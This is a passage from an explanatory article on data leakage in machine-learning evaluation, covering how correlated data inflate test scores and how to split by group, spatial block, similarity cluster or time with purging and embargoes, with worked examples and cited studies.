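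The inflation there was still only 0.06, because the honest score left so little room above it. The same limit explains why age, with a clean correlation of 0.80, gained so little from any leak in the table. With weaker honest scores the fall can be enormous. In one team's comparison, *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, two standard tree-based methods scored between 96% and 100% under leaky splits and lost 28 to 59 points once the test people were new. (The measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes.)

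The inflation also depends on how much a model can memorise. In the 2,047 tables, duplicated rows helped naive Bayes least and unrestricted decision trees most. At 10% duplication, the effect relative to its spread across datasets was three times as large for the trees as for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes only summarises each feature within each class, whereas an unrestricted tree can keep splitting until it fits every training row separately. A nearest-neighbour model finds the test row's duplicate in the training data.

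Leakage can change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model with a small neural network at predicting how strongly short proteins act against microbes. Under a random split, the network achieved a correlation of 0.66 and the linear model 0.60. When the split kept similar sequences on the same side, both fell to about 0.51. Leakage can also hide a difference between models. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) tests models that assign product codes to purchase records from two US states. On one state's records, a random split showed no clear difference between a nearest-neighbour method and a fine-tuned language model, but the language model led by 2.3 to 3.6 points under three stricter splits.

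### Does more data help?

For some leaks it does. The researcher who worked with the 2,047 tables also repeated three leaks on subsamples of the larger tables. Oversampling here means copying cases of the rarer class before splitting the data, so that copies end up in both the training and test sets.

| Rows | Best configuration on test data | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
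| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not tested |

With more genuine rows, the model relies less on the copies, and scores vary less by chance. Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar pattern when features were selected on all the data. With 400 people from the largest study, the leak raised the correlation for reasoning by between 0.17 and 0.67. When all of its roughly 7,800 people were included, that study was the least affected of the four.

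Small samples also make a leak's effect unpredictable. With 100 people from the same study, putting relatives in both the training and test data changed a single cross-validation score for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. A team that runs one clean and one leaky analysis on 100 people could easily conclude that the leak did no harm.

But adding rows doesn't remove dependence if they keep coming from the same sources. Gupta's dataset has 1.26 million purchase records, and under a random split about 61% of the test rows repeat text from the training data, because organisations keep buying the same things. On the California records, his best simple model classified 56.0% of repeated descriptions correctly and 31.9% of new ones. Some of that gap may be because items bought often are easier to classify.

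The higher figure is partly valid, because a purchasing department will see repeated items. When Gupta tested on the final year of the California data, 46% of the rows still repeated earlier text. The lower figure is the right one for new items. In a commercial product that Gupta describes, reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for new items, close to the benchmark's estimate. Reviewer acceptance isn't quite the same as accuracy, but few leakage studies check their results against actual use at all.

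### How many published results are affected?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the true number is far higher, because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

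The list cannot be used to estimate an overall rate, because it combines 41 critical reviews that chose their papers in different ways. The proportion of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review. The list also includes papers that had no separate test set. A paper on the list may still have a correct conclusion, since some leaks barely change the score.

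Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers on predicting civil war and reran the analyses. The papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, but after correction the advantage disappeared in every case. In one paper, the error was filling in missing values in the training and test data together. This is an estimation leak, the class of leak that made almost no difference in the 2,047 tables.

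## How should related data be kept on one side of a split?

An evaluator can prevent related observations from inflating a score by putting each related group entirely in training or entirely in testing. How to form the groups depends on what the evaluator knows about the relationships. The evaluator can group patient data by identifier and field survey data by coordinates. Protein sequences may have neither, so the evaluator has to infer which ones are related from their similarity.

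| Method | Procedure | Training data given up |
|---|---|---|
| Group holdout | Draw some groups at random and test once on all their observations | The groups drawn |
| Group k-fold | Deal whole groups into k folds and test on each fold in turn | About 1/k of the groups in each fit |
| Leave-one-group-out | Test on each group in turn | One group in each fit |
| Spatial blocks | Divide the map into blocks and treat each block as a group | The blocks in the test fold |
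| Buffered leave-one-out | Test on one point and drop all other points within a set distance | Everything inside the buffer |
| Similarity clusters | Link items that are more alike than a threshold and treat each linked cluster as a group | The test clusters, plus any training items that still resemble a test item |

### Splitting by group

In the running example of 20 patients with ten recordings each, splitting the patients into five folds of four leaves 160 recordings to train each model. A random five-fold split of the recordings also leaves 160, so a lower score under the split by patient is not due to less training data.

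Leave-one-patient-out trains on 190 recordings each time but requires fitting the model 20 times. Like ordinary leave-one-out, it also unbalances the classes in every split. Using folds of two ill and two healthy patients avoids this imbalance.

Splitting by group takes more care when the groups differ in size. If one hospital supplies half the recordings, holding it out halves the training set, and averaging scores over recordings gives that hospital half the weight. For a claim about new hospitals, it usually makes more sense to weight each hospital's score equally.

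### Which level to hold out

Groups are often nested. For example, the 20 patients might come from four hospitals, with five at each. The evaluator should first name the intended use, then hold out whole groups at the highest level that will be new in that use.

| Intended use | Highest new level | What to hold out | Recordings left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More recordings of these patients | Recording | A fifth of the recordings, the latest ones if the model will predict later ones | 160 |
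| New patients at these hospitals | Patient | All recordings of four patients | 160 |
| Patients at new hospitals | Hospital | All patients of one hospital | 150 |

Holding out a hospital also holds out its patients, as long as none of them attended another hospital. If some did, the evaluator must also remove their recordings at other hospitals from training. Developers of detectors for unsafe AI behaviour may need to hold out whole datasets, as a later section explains.

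Grouping data at too high a level tests the model on a harder problem than it will face and leaves fewer units to test on, in this case four hospitals instead of 20 patients.

Comparing scores under different splits can help show which levels of grouping matter. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk in Canada from satellite positions. When they split the positions at random, the model appeared to predict extremely well. Keeping each elk's positions together lowered the score and made it vary more between folds. Also keeping elk with overlapping home ranges together did not lower the score further, so the dependence that mattered was within individual animals. Including a separate term for each elk in the model did not prevent the random split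 from inflating the score.

### How large should a block or buffer be?

Spatial data often have no natural groups, so the evaluator has to draw the boundaries. The first step is to measure how far correlation extends, usually with a *variogram*. For all pairs of points about a distance d apart, this averages half the squared difference between their values:

$$\gamma(d)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{average}\,(z_i-z_j)^2 .$$

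Neighbouring points have similar values, so γ starts low. It rises with distance and levels off at the *range*, beyond which two points are no more alike than any other pair.

blockCV's *Block cross-validation for species distribution modelling*, a guide to a software package, works through an example with 500 simulated records of a species in Australia. The range is 362 km, so the guide uses blocks 360 km wide and deals them into five folds. It calculates the range from the species records themselves, and warns that the range of the model's residuals may be different.

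Roberts and colleagues recommend the residual range only as a minimum, and advise checking the raw data for correlation too. A flexible model can use a variable such as climate as a stand-in for location, which makes its residuals look independent even though it has partly memorised the locations.

In their main simulation, they generated 100 landscapes of 50 × 50 cells, in which a species' abundance depended on four spatially correlated variables. They trained a random forest on each landscape and measured its true error on the other 99. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low, while blocks and buffers came much closer. A buffer with a radius equal to the residual range, about ten cells, was enough, but blocks had to be substantially wider than that.

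The difference follows from geometry. A point near the edge of a block has training points just across the boundary. If a square block of side b has training data all around it, and the range is r, only points more than r from every edge are clear of correlated training data. Their share of the block is

$$\left(1-\frac{2r}{b}\right)^2 \quad\text{for } b>2r,$$

and zero for smaller blocks. With a range of ten cells, a block 20 cells wide has no such points, and in a block 40 cells wide they make up only a quarter. In the Australian example, every test point is within 180 km of its block's edge, half the range. Such blocks reduce the dependence but do not remove it.

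A buffer avoids this problem because it surrounds the test point itself. A buffer with a radius of ten cells around a cell in the middle of the simulated landscape removes 317 of the 2,500 cells, or 13%. However, this method requires a separate fit for every test point. Time series need a similar gap, which the next section covers.

Larger blocks can also force the model to extrapolate. If one block contains all the coldest places, removing it means testing the model at temperatures absent from the training data. In the simulation, the blocked estimates were closest to the true error when the test cells had conditions similar to those in the training data. Roberts and colleagues suggest spreading the blocks of each fold across the map, for instance in a checkerboard. Another option is to draw many random assignments of blocks to folds and keep the one with the most similar folds. If there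 is time for the extra fits, making every block its own fold leaves the most training data.

The score may keep falling however far apart the training and test data are. In a study of Douglas fir in western North America, residual correlation was almost gone beyond 220 km, but the AUC kept falling at much larger separations. Roberts and colleagues suspect that competition, disease and local adaptation change from region to region. If so, the variogram alone cannot determine the right separation, which also depends on how far from the training data the model will have to predict.

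### Clustering near-duplicates first

When items have neither group labels nor coordinates, the evaluator can build groups from similarity.

1. Choose a measure of similarity and a threshold, such as 50% identical positions in two protein sequences.
2. Link every pair of items above the threshold.
3. Treat each set of connected items as a group, and put it entirely in training or entirely in testing.

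The third step can fail because links form chains. If A resembles B, B resembles C and so on, a single group may contain most of the dataset. The algorithm in *Refnd* can therefore break large groups into smaller, densely linked ones. Some links then cross the split, so the algorithm deletes every training item that is still linked to a test item.

In the study's test on 11,059 short proteins, the cleaning removed roughly a fifth of the data, leaving an average of about 8,870 proteins. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers cut the other splits' training sets to the same size. The table adds a third split to the two compared in the previous section. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured strength against *E. coli*.

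| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clusters from MMseqs2, a standard tool | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save time, and many test proteins still had a training neighbour above the 50% threshold. Besides reporting that a split used a clustering tool, the evaluator should therefore measure how similar each test item is to its nearest training item.

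One of the study's checks makes it less likely that the Refnd scores were lower because the split had produced an unusually hard test set. Under a random split, the network's correlation was 0.73 on the 1,494 test proteins that were at least 80% identical to a training protein. On the 231 that were at most 50% identical to any training protein, it was 0.50, almost the same as under the Refnd split.

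### When is blocking too strict?

Roberts and colleagues recommend blocking wherever the data have a dependence structure, even if the residuals show no sign of it. They argue that a slightly pessimistic score does less harm than false confidence. They accept that a random split can be fair if the model will only predict within the same places and times, or for the same individuals.

Rabinowicz and Rosset object to blocking as a general rule, because correlation does not in itself make ordinary cross-validation biased. Let $(x_k, y_k)$ be the features and answer of a held-out case, $T_{-k}$ the data used to train its model, and $(x_{te}, y_{te})$ a future case. If features are drawn in the same way in testing and in use, ordinary cross-validation is unbiased when

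$$P(y_k \mid x_k, T_{-k}) = P(y_{te} \mid x_{te}, T_{-k}) .$$

In words, the training data must carry as much information about the held-out answer as they will about a future one.

Survey points on a map meet this condition if they are scattered at random and the aim is to fill in the area between them. Each held-out point is then about as close to the remaining points as a new location would be. If the 500 Australian records were scattered at random over the country's 7.7 million square kilometres, a new location would be about 60 km from the nearest record on average. A 360 km buffer would test the model at distances that never arise in making this map, and so overstate its error. Blocks at the edge of the map are also a problem, as Rabinowicz and Rosset point out, because predicting them means extrapolating beyond the surveyed area.

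There are two good defences of blocking. First, surveys often cluster around roads and towns, so a held-out record may have a neighbour 1 km away while most of the map is 50 km from any record. A random split then overestimates performance even within the surveyed area. Second, people also use cross-validation to find out which model form is right. In a simulation with 50 species, Roberts and colleagues found that methods that ignored the relatedness of species selected the correct form in only 12% to 18% of runs, and often selected one that was too complex. Blocked cross-validation selected the correct form much more often.

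*Nearest-neighbour distance matching*, which blockCV implements and credits to a 2022 paper by Milà and colleagues, is a compromise between the two positions. The evaluator samples many locations where the model will predict and records how far each is from its nearest training point. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the method then removes neighbours of the test points until the distances from test to training points have a distribution similar to that of the recorded distances. It removes almost nothing if the records are scattered at random, but creates buffers if they are clustered. The package's example samples 10,000 locations and always keeps at least 10% of the records for training.

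*Refnd* recommends the same idea for choosing a similarity threshold. Developers should collect sequences like those the model will be used on, measure how far each is from the training set, and choose the threshold that puts test sequences at about the same distance.

Distance matching probably settles most of the dispute over maps, since both sides want the test to resemble how the model will be used. However, it matches only distances, so it will not reveal when a relationship learned in one region fails in another.

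### Correcting the score instead of the split

Rabinowicz and Rosset also offer an alternative to blocking, which is to keep the random folds and add an estimate of the bias. For squared error, their estimator amounts to

$$\mathrm{CV}_c = \mathrm{CV} + 2\,(C_{cv} - C_{use}) .$$

Here $C_{cv}$ is the average covariance between a held-out answer and the model's prediction of it, given the features, and $C_{use}$ is the same quantity for future cases. If the two are equal, the score needs no correction. If future cases come from unrelated groups, $C_{use}$ is zero.

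For linear models, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, so the covariances have explicit formulas:

$$C_{cv}=\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_{cv}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,y)\big), \qquad C_{use}=h_{te}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_{tr},y_{te}) .$$

The matrix $H_{cv}$ holds the weights used in cross-validation, and $h_{te}$ holds the weights for a future case.

Suppose the 200 recordings have a numerical outcome, and differences between patients have a variance of 1. If a model predicts each recording's outcome as the plain average of the other 199, the nine recordings from the same patient get 9/199 of the weight, so the correction for new patients is 2 × 9/199, or 0.09. If a model puts half its weight on those nine, the correction is 2 × 0.5, or 1.0. For new patients at known hospitals, the covariance due to hospitals appears in both terms and cancels.

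In a simulation with 400 observations, the corrected estimate averaged 60.1, against a true error of 60.0. But single estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so any one of them could easily be off by a fifth. Rabinowicz and Rosset also predicted how much shoppers would spend, training on 100 customers and testing on 900 others. The best model used only the product category. The corrected score ranked it first, while ordinary cross-validation favoured adding customer details.

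Yuval and Rosset extend the method to classification and deep learning in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*. They show that the criterion for unbiasedness holds for any measure of error. For the error rate, with answers and predictions coded as 0 or 1, the correction formula is the same as for squared error. Most classifiers have no explicit weights, so they estimate the covariance by simulation. They fit a model that includes group effects, use it to generate many artificial sets of answers, each with new group effects, and retrain on each set.

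Retraining a large neural network that many times takes too much computation. The authors instead restart training briefly from the fitted network, or update only its last layer. They tested last-layer updates on a network that detects smiles, training it on about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and testing it on 900 other people. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of the bias. Brief restarts reduced the bias for Airbnb listings in new locations, but worked less well for a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The authors expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias.

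The correction requires no held-out groups, so it saves training data, but it depends on a good model of the correlations. It also assumes that the features of new cases relate to the training features in the same way that those of held-out cases do. This assumption fails when features identify individuals, because a held-out recording resembles training recordings from the same patient, while a new patient's recording may not resemble any of the training data. Splitting by group does not need this assumption, so it is safer when there are enough groups.

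### What to do with three or four groups

With only four hospitals, leave-one-hospital-out is still the right design for a claim about new hospitals, but it gives just four results. Suppose the accuracies are 82%, 74%, 68% and 56%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 11 points. With three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 87%, and it is probably still too narrow because the models share training data. The team should report all four scores, since the 56% may matter more to a new hospital than the mean.

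Consistent results across hospitals are weak evidence too. If two models are equally good, one of them will beat the other at all four hospitals about one time in eight. Holding out pairs of hospitals gives six test sets instead of four, but the data still come from the same four hospitals, as discussed in a later section.

Tuning is also difficult with only four hospitals. If the team holds out one for testing and another for choosing settings, only two remain for training, so it is usually better to fix the settings in advance. Correcting the score does not solve the problem, because the correction needs the variance between hospitals, which four hospitals estimate poorly. If hospital effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for that variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate, even if the team could observe the four effects exactly.

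Often the best option is to make a narrower claim. The team can split by patient, report accuracy for new patients at these four hospitals, and give the hospital-level scores separately as a rough indication of how well the model transfers. More recordings from the same hospitals will not support a claim about new hospitals. Roberts and colleagues make the same point about animals that move as one herd, and about maps that no arrangement of blocks can divide into independent parts because correlation extends over more than half the area. If the team can recruit only 20 more patients, one from each of 20 new hospitals will show more about transfer than five more from each of the current four.

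## How should data ordered in time be split?

Rows close together in time resemble each other, as nearby points on a map do, so an evaluator can again hold out whole blocks and leave a gap around them. But a model in use can learn only from the past, whereas a model tested on a block from the middle of a series is also trained on data from after that block.

### Autocorrelation, overlapping labels and drift

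*Autocorrelation*, the correlation between values of the same series at different times, is very strong in data from fast sensors. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian icebreaker from about 3.9 million records taken at one-second intervals. Under a random split, nearly every test record had a training record from a second or two away. A random forest reached an R² of 0.99 and XGBoost, another tree-based method, reached 0.98. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) Under a chronological split, these scores fell to −0.36 and −0.10, while penalised linear models improved.

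Autocorrelation may not explain the whole drop. The records run from August to June, so the later ones probably include different weather, ice and routes. Tree-based models cannot predict values outside the range of their training data, but linear models can, which would fit the pattern.

*Overlapping labels* occur when a label takes time to become known. Suppose each day's label is the change in a price over the next ten days. The labels for successive days then share nine of their ten daily changes. Even if the daily changes are independent, labels d days apart have a correlation of (10 − d)/10, which falls from 0.9 at one day to zero at ten.

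*Drift* is a change over time in the process that generates the data, and it can occur even when rows are independent. If a shop raises its prices in July, each sale may still be independent of the others. A random split would let the model train on some July sales before predicting the rest, but in use it would have had to predict sales at the new prices after training only on sales at the old ones.

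A gap between training and test data reduces leakage from autocorrelation and overlapping labels. It does not account for drift, so the evaluator also has to train on earlier data and test on later data.

### One series, seven ways to split it

Suppose a team has 1,000 daily rows. Each day's features are available that evening, but the label takes another ten days to resolve. The team has waited until day 1,010, so every row has a label. The table shows which rows each scheme uses, with one example fit for schemes that have many.

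| Scheme | Test rows | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Last-block holdout | 801–1000 | 1–790 |
| Expanding walk-forward | 201–400, 401–600, 601–800, 801–1000 | 1–190, 1–390, 1–590, 1–790 |
| Rolling walk-forward | The same four blocks | 1–190, 201–390, 401–590, 601–790 |
| Contiguous 5-fold, third fold | 401–600 | 1–400 and 601–1000 |
| h-block, h = 10, row 500 | 500 | 1–489 and 511–1000 |
| hv-block, h = 10, third fold | 401–600 | 1–390 and 611–1000 |
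| Purged 5-fold with a 20-day embargo, third fold | 401–600 | 1–390 and 631–1000 |

Even the last-block holdout has to drop the last ten training rows, 791 to 800. On day 801 the labels of rows 792 to 800 are still unknown, and the label of row 791 becomes known only that day. A model trained on these rows would use labels that nobody had when the first test prediction was due.

Walk-forward evaluation repeats the holdout at several dates. An expanding window keeps all earlier rows, so its four fits use 490 training rows on average. A rolling window drops the oldest rows and trains on 190 each time, which makes sense if old data have become misleading.

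Contiguous k-fold cross-validation skips the usual shuffling, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of time. It tests every row and trains on 800 rows each time, some of them later than the test block. Only rows near the test block's two edges are close in time to training rows, so 90% of the rows in a 200-day block are more than ten days from any training row.

The h-block method is buffered leave-one-out applied to time, with a buffer of h rows on each side. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to a statistics package, credits it to Burman and colleagues in 1994. For a test row t in a series of T rows, the training set in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) is

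$$\{1,\dots,t-h-1,\;\; t+h+1,\dots,T\}.$$

This takes 1,000 fits in the example. The hv-block method tests a whole block at once and needs only five.

*Purging* removes the training rows whose labels depend on the same days as the test labels. In this example it removes the same rows as hv-block with h = 10. An *embargo* then removes further rows after the test block. The full list for five folds is:

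| Test block | Purged rows | Embargoed rows | Rows left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 201–210 | 211–230 | 770 |
| 201–400 | 191–200 and 401–410 | 411–430 | 760 |
| 401–600 | 391–400 and 601–610 | 611–630 | 760 |
| 601–800 | 591–600 and 801–810 | 811–830 | 760 |
| 801–1000 | 791–800 | none | 790 |

Purging may not be enough. For example, the label of training row 615 covers days 616 to 625 and doesn't overlap with any test label. But one of the row's features might be a 20-day average over days 596 to 615. That average would include days 601 to 610, which determine the label of test row 600, so the training row would contain information about that test label.

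The embargo applies only after the test block because, in use, the model will also start making predictions soon after its training data ends. An extra gap before the block would make the test harder than the real task. If the team plans to run each model for 200 days before retraining it, a 200-day test block already includes predictions made up to 200 days after training.

### How wide should the gap be?

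The gap should be long enough that the data after it depend little on the data before it. The *β-mixing coefficient* measures how much dependence remains between the series up to some day and the series from d days later onwards. It is the largest possible difference, over all events that involve both parts, between an event's actual probability and the probability it would have if the two parts were independent.

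In symbols, let $P_{a,d}$ be the joint distribution of the rows up to day a and the rows from day a + d onwards. Let $P^{\mathrm{ind}}_{a,d}$ be the distribution in which each part has the same probabilities as before but the two are independent. Then

$$\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(d)=\sup_{a}\,\sup_{A}\,\bigl|P_{a,d}(A)-P^{\mathrm{ind}}_{a,d}(A)\bigr| ,$$

where sup means the largest value over all days a and all events A. For many processes the coefficient shrinks exponentially, so that $\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(d)\le Ce^{-d/\tau}$, where τ is the length of the memory in days. If values one day apart have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor each day, τ is about 9.5 days. After a 20-day embargo, 12% of the correlation remains.

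Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, uses the coefficient to limit the damage from training on the future. Let δ be the distance from a test row to the first training row after it, and let M be the largest possible size of the loss, the penalty for an error. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on the test row and $\tilde\ell$ the loss it would have if the future training data were independent of everything up to that row. Then

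$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell]\bigr|\le 2M\,\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(\delta).$$

The bound depends on how near the future data are, not on how much of them the model uses. In practice, Li recommends a gap equal to the time a label takes to resolve plus two to three times τ. In the example, this gap is about 29 to 39 days after the test block, and the 10 purged and 20 embargoed rows just reach it.

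That rule does not guarantee that leakage will be small. If the score counts errors as 0 or 1, then M = 1. With C = 1, the upper bound on leakage is 27 percentage points for an embargo of 2τ and 10 points for 3τ. To guarantee less than one point, the team would need an embargo of 5.3τ, or about 50 days. The shorter embargo is enough only if the actual leakage is well below the worst case, as it usually should be, since few models can exploit all the dependence in the data.

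A team also can't measure the coefficient directly, because it covers every possible event. Autocorrelation is the usual substitute, but it can miss dependence. For example, daily price changes may be almost uncorrelated even though large changes, up or down, come in clusters. The autocorrelation of the features and of the model's losses is therefore worth checking too.

### Why every scheme gives something up

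An evaluator wants each fit to use most of the data, the tests together to cover most of the series, and no model to train on data from after its test period. Li proves that no scheme can do all three. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint, but its central counting argument is short enough to check.

For a series of T rows, define three fractions:

- α is the number of training rows in the smallest fit, divided by T.
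- β is the number of rows that serve as test rows in any fit, divided by T. (It is unrelated to the mixing coefficient.)
- Λ measures training on the future. For each fit, count the training rows later than its earliest test row. Λ is the largest of these counts, divided by T.

Every scheme then satisfies

$$\alpha+\beta\le 1+\Lambda .$$

To prove this, let p be the earliest test row in the whole scheme. All test rows lie between p and T, so βT is at most T − p + 1. Therefore, at most (1 − β)T rows come before p.

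A fit that tests row p has at least αT training rows, of which at most (1 − β)T can come before p. The remaining rows, at least αT − (1 − β)T of them, come after p and count towards Λ. Dividing by T gives the inequality Λ ≥ α + β − 1.

The table checks it on the example. The first three rows ignore the ten-day gaps.

| Scheme | α | β | Λ | α + β | 1 + Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-block holdout | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
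| Expanding walk-forward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-fold | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Purged 5-fold with embargo | 0.76 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.76 | 1.77 |

If Λ is zero, α and β cannot add up to more than 1. Holdout and walk-forward evaluation both reach this limit, so no other scheme can improve on both fractions without training on future data. A fully purged scheme still trains on future data. Its Λ is almost as large as that of ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, although the future data are further from the test data.

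Walk-forward scores tend to be pessimistic because the early fits have few rows, and they can favour simple models over complex ones, which usually gain more from extra data. The holdout has less of this problem but tests only one period. Li shows that no calculation from the tested 20% of the series can rule out an error rate 10 points higher in the other 80%, so any estimate of the average error over the whole series could be wrong by at least 4 points.

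### A test on pure noise

Shuffled and contiguous 5-fold cross-validation have the same α and β and almost exactly the same Λ. To show how differently they can behave, Li generated 3,000 days of independent random returns and labeled each day with the sum of the next 20 returns. The features were four moving averages of past returns, which change slowly from day to day. The model found the training row with the most similar features and used that row's label as its prediction. Past returns could not predict future ones, so the correlation between predictions and labels should have been zero.

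| Scheme | Average correlation over 8 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold, 20-day gaps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward, 20-day gap | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Holdout of the last 20%, 20-day gap | +0.044 | 0.028 |

When rows are shuffled, the training row most similar to a test row is often from the day before or after, and their labels share 19 of 20 returns. In contiguous folds, only test rows within 19 days of one of the four internal boundaries share any returns with a training row, about 5% of the series. With 100 folds of 30 days each, every test row would share returns with a training row, so contiguous folds are safe only when they are long compared with the memory.

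Li also removed all training rows within g days of each test row. The false correlation fell from 0.34 at g = 0 to 0.13 at two days, 0.04 at six and about zero from 14 days on. It reached this level before the full 20-day gap, which supports the view that actual leakage is smaller than the bound. However, the experiment used one simple model and data with no memory beyond 40-day moving averages and 20-day labels. The last two rows of the table are within two standard errors of zero, and the holdout result is the noisiest because it has only 600 test rows.

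### When are shuffled folds valid?

An *autoregressive* model predicts each value of a series from the values just before it. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated.

Suppose each day's value is 0.9 times the previous day's value plus a random shock. If a model takes the previous day's value as input, only the shock is left to predict, and the shocks on other days don't help predict it. Rows close in time then have similar features but unrelated errors, and similar features alone inflate the test score only a little.

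The model can include more past values than it needs, because it still contains the right model as a special case. If it includes too few, the errors become correlated and the argument fails, as *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* also warns. The team can check for this with the Ljung–Box test, which looks for autocorrelation in the residuals. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar {forecast}* documents a function that runs k-fold cross-validation for autoregressive models and applies this test at 24 lags by default. If the test finds autocorrelation, the team should not rely on the k-fold score.

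The exception doesn't cover the example with ten-day labels, because forecasts made on successive days fail to predict nine of the same shocks, so their errors are correlated. Christoph Bergmeir also notes, in his part of the review *Forecasting* (2020), that many forecasting methods process a series step by step and have trouble with the gaps left by k-fold cross-validation.

*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that cross-validation on time series is biased in general, including for vector autoregressions, which model several series together, and even for models whose errors cannot be predicted from the past. One possible cause is that a held-out value reappears as a feature in the next training row, so the fitted model is never fully independent of it. This effect should be small when a few coefficients are fitted to a long series, but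 with 50 or 100 rows it is safer not to assume that unpredictable errors make cross-validation unbiased.

### What comparisons on real series found

Bergmeir and colleagues also reported that k-fold cross-validation estimated errors better than testing on the end of the series. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) object that such comparisons were unfair because cross-validation averaged several tests, while the other method used only one. The series were also *stationary*, meaning their statistical properties did not change over time, and most were artificial.

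Their own comparison covered 11 methods on 62 real series, with half-hourly to daily values. Each method estimated a model's error from the first 70% of a series, and the researchers compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30%. One method, *repeated holdout*, picks ten random dates and, for each, trains on the stretch before it (60% of the available data) and tests on the stretch after it (10%).

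On the 31 series that drifted, the single and repeated holdouts ranked best on average and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. On the 31 stationary series, shuffled cross-validation ranked first, just ahead of the repeated holdout. That ranking did not hold when the same researchers enlarged the collection to 174 series. Cross-validation with contiguous folds then ranked first on the stationary series, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. The repeated holdout still ranked first on the series that drifted.

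In the 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the holdout and walk-forward methods tended to overestimate it, which fits the tradeoff described above. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were, though, and they varied widely from series to series.

Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no support for the common argument that cross-validation suits short series because it uses the data more fully. On simulated series of 200 values, cross-validation did beat a single holdout in all three processes they tried. But in one of the three, walk-forward evaluation with a gap did better still, so part of the advantage came from testing more than once.

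In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) studied drift by making the process generating the data change slowly. Common cross-validation schemes often had the largest bias and variance, and schemes that tested models on data from after the training period gave better estimates.

### Which scheme suits which series?

If the memory is short and the process is stable, purged contiguous folds with an embargo are the best choice. In the example, this method tests on all 1,000 rows and trains on at least 760 each time, while expanding walk-forward evaluation trains on an average of 490. The next section examines a variant, *combinatorial purged cross-validation*, which holds out several blocks at once.

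When the data has a long memory, the embargo removes too much training data. With τ = 100 days, Li's rule would require an embargo of 200 to 300 rows. The third fold would keep only 480 to 580 training rows, and the fourth would lose every row after its test block, which makes it a walk-forward fit. The team may as well use walk-forward evaluation for every fold. It needs no embargo, because any dependence of the test rows on earlier training rows will also exist when the system is in use. A long memory also makes the test results correlated, so their standard error needs a correction that a later section explains.

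Under drift, walk-forward evaluation is again the right choice, even when the data have short memory. A model trained on both sides of a test block has already been fitted to the conditions it is tested on, and an embargo of a few weeks will not change that. The training window, whether expanding or rolling, should match the one the team will use after release. The team should report each block's score together with the amount of training data, since an average could hide a steady decline. Even then, the scores measure performance under past changes, and the next change may be different.

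A team that doesn't know whether its series drifts can check by scoring the same block in two ways. For rows 601 to 800, purged 5-fold cross-validation trains on 760 rows, including 170 from after the block, while walk-forward evaluation trains only on the 590 of these that come before it. To keep the training sets the same size, the team can draw 590 of the 760 rows at random for the 5-fold model. If the model does clearly better with the random draw over several blocks, either the process drifts or the embargo is too short, and the team should trust the walk-forward score.

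Tuning can combine both approaches. In the example, the team could use purged folds within rows 1 to 790 to choose settings, retrain on all 790 rows, and then test once on rows 801 to 1000. Under strong drift, it should choose settings by walk-forward evaluation instead, because purged folds may favour a model that does well only when its training data includes rows later than those it predicts.

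## What do combinatorial holdout schemes add?

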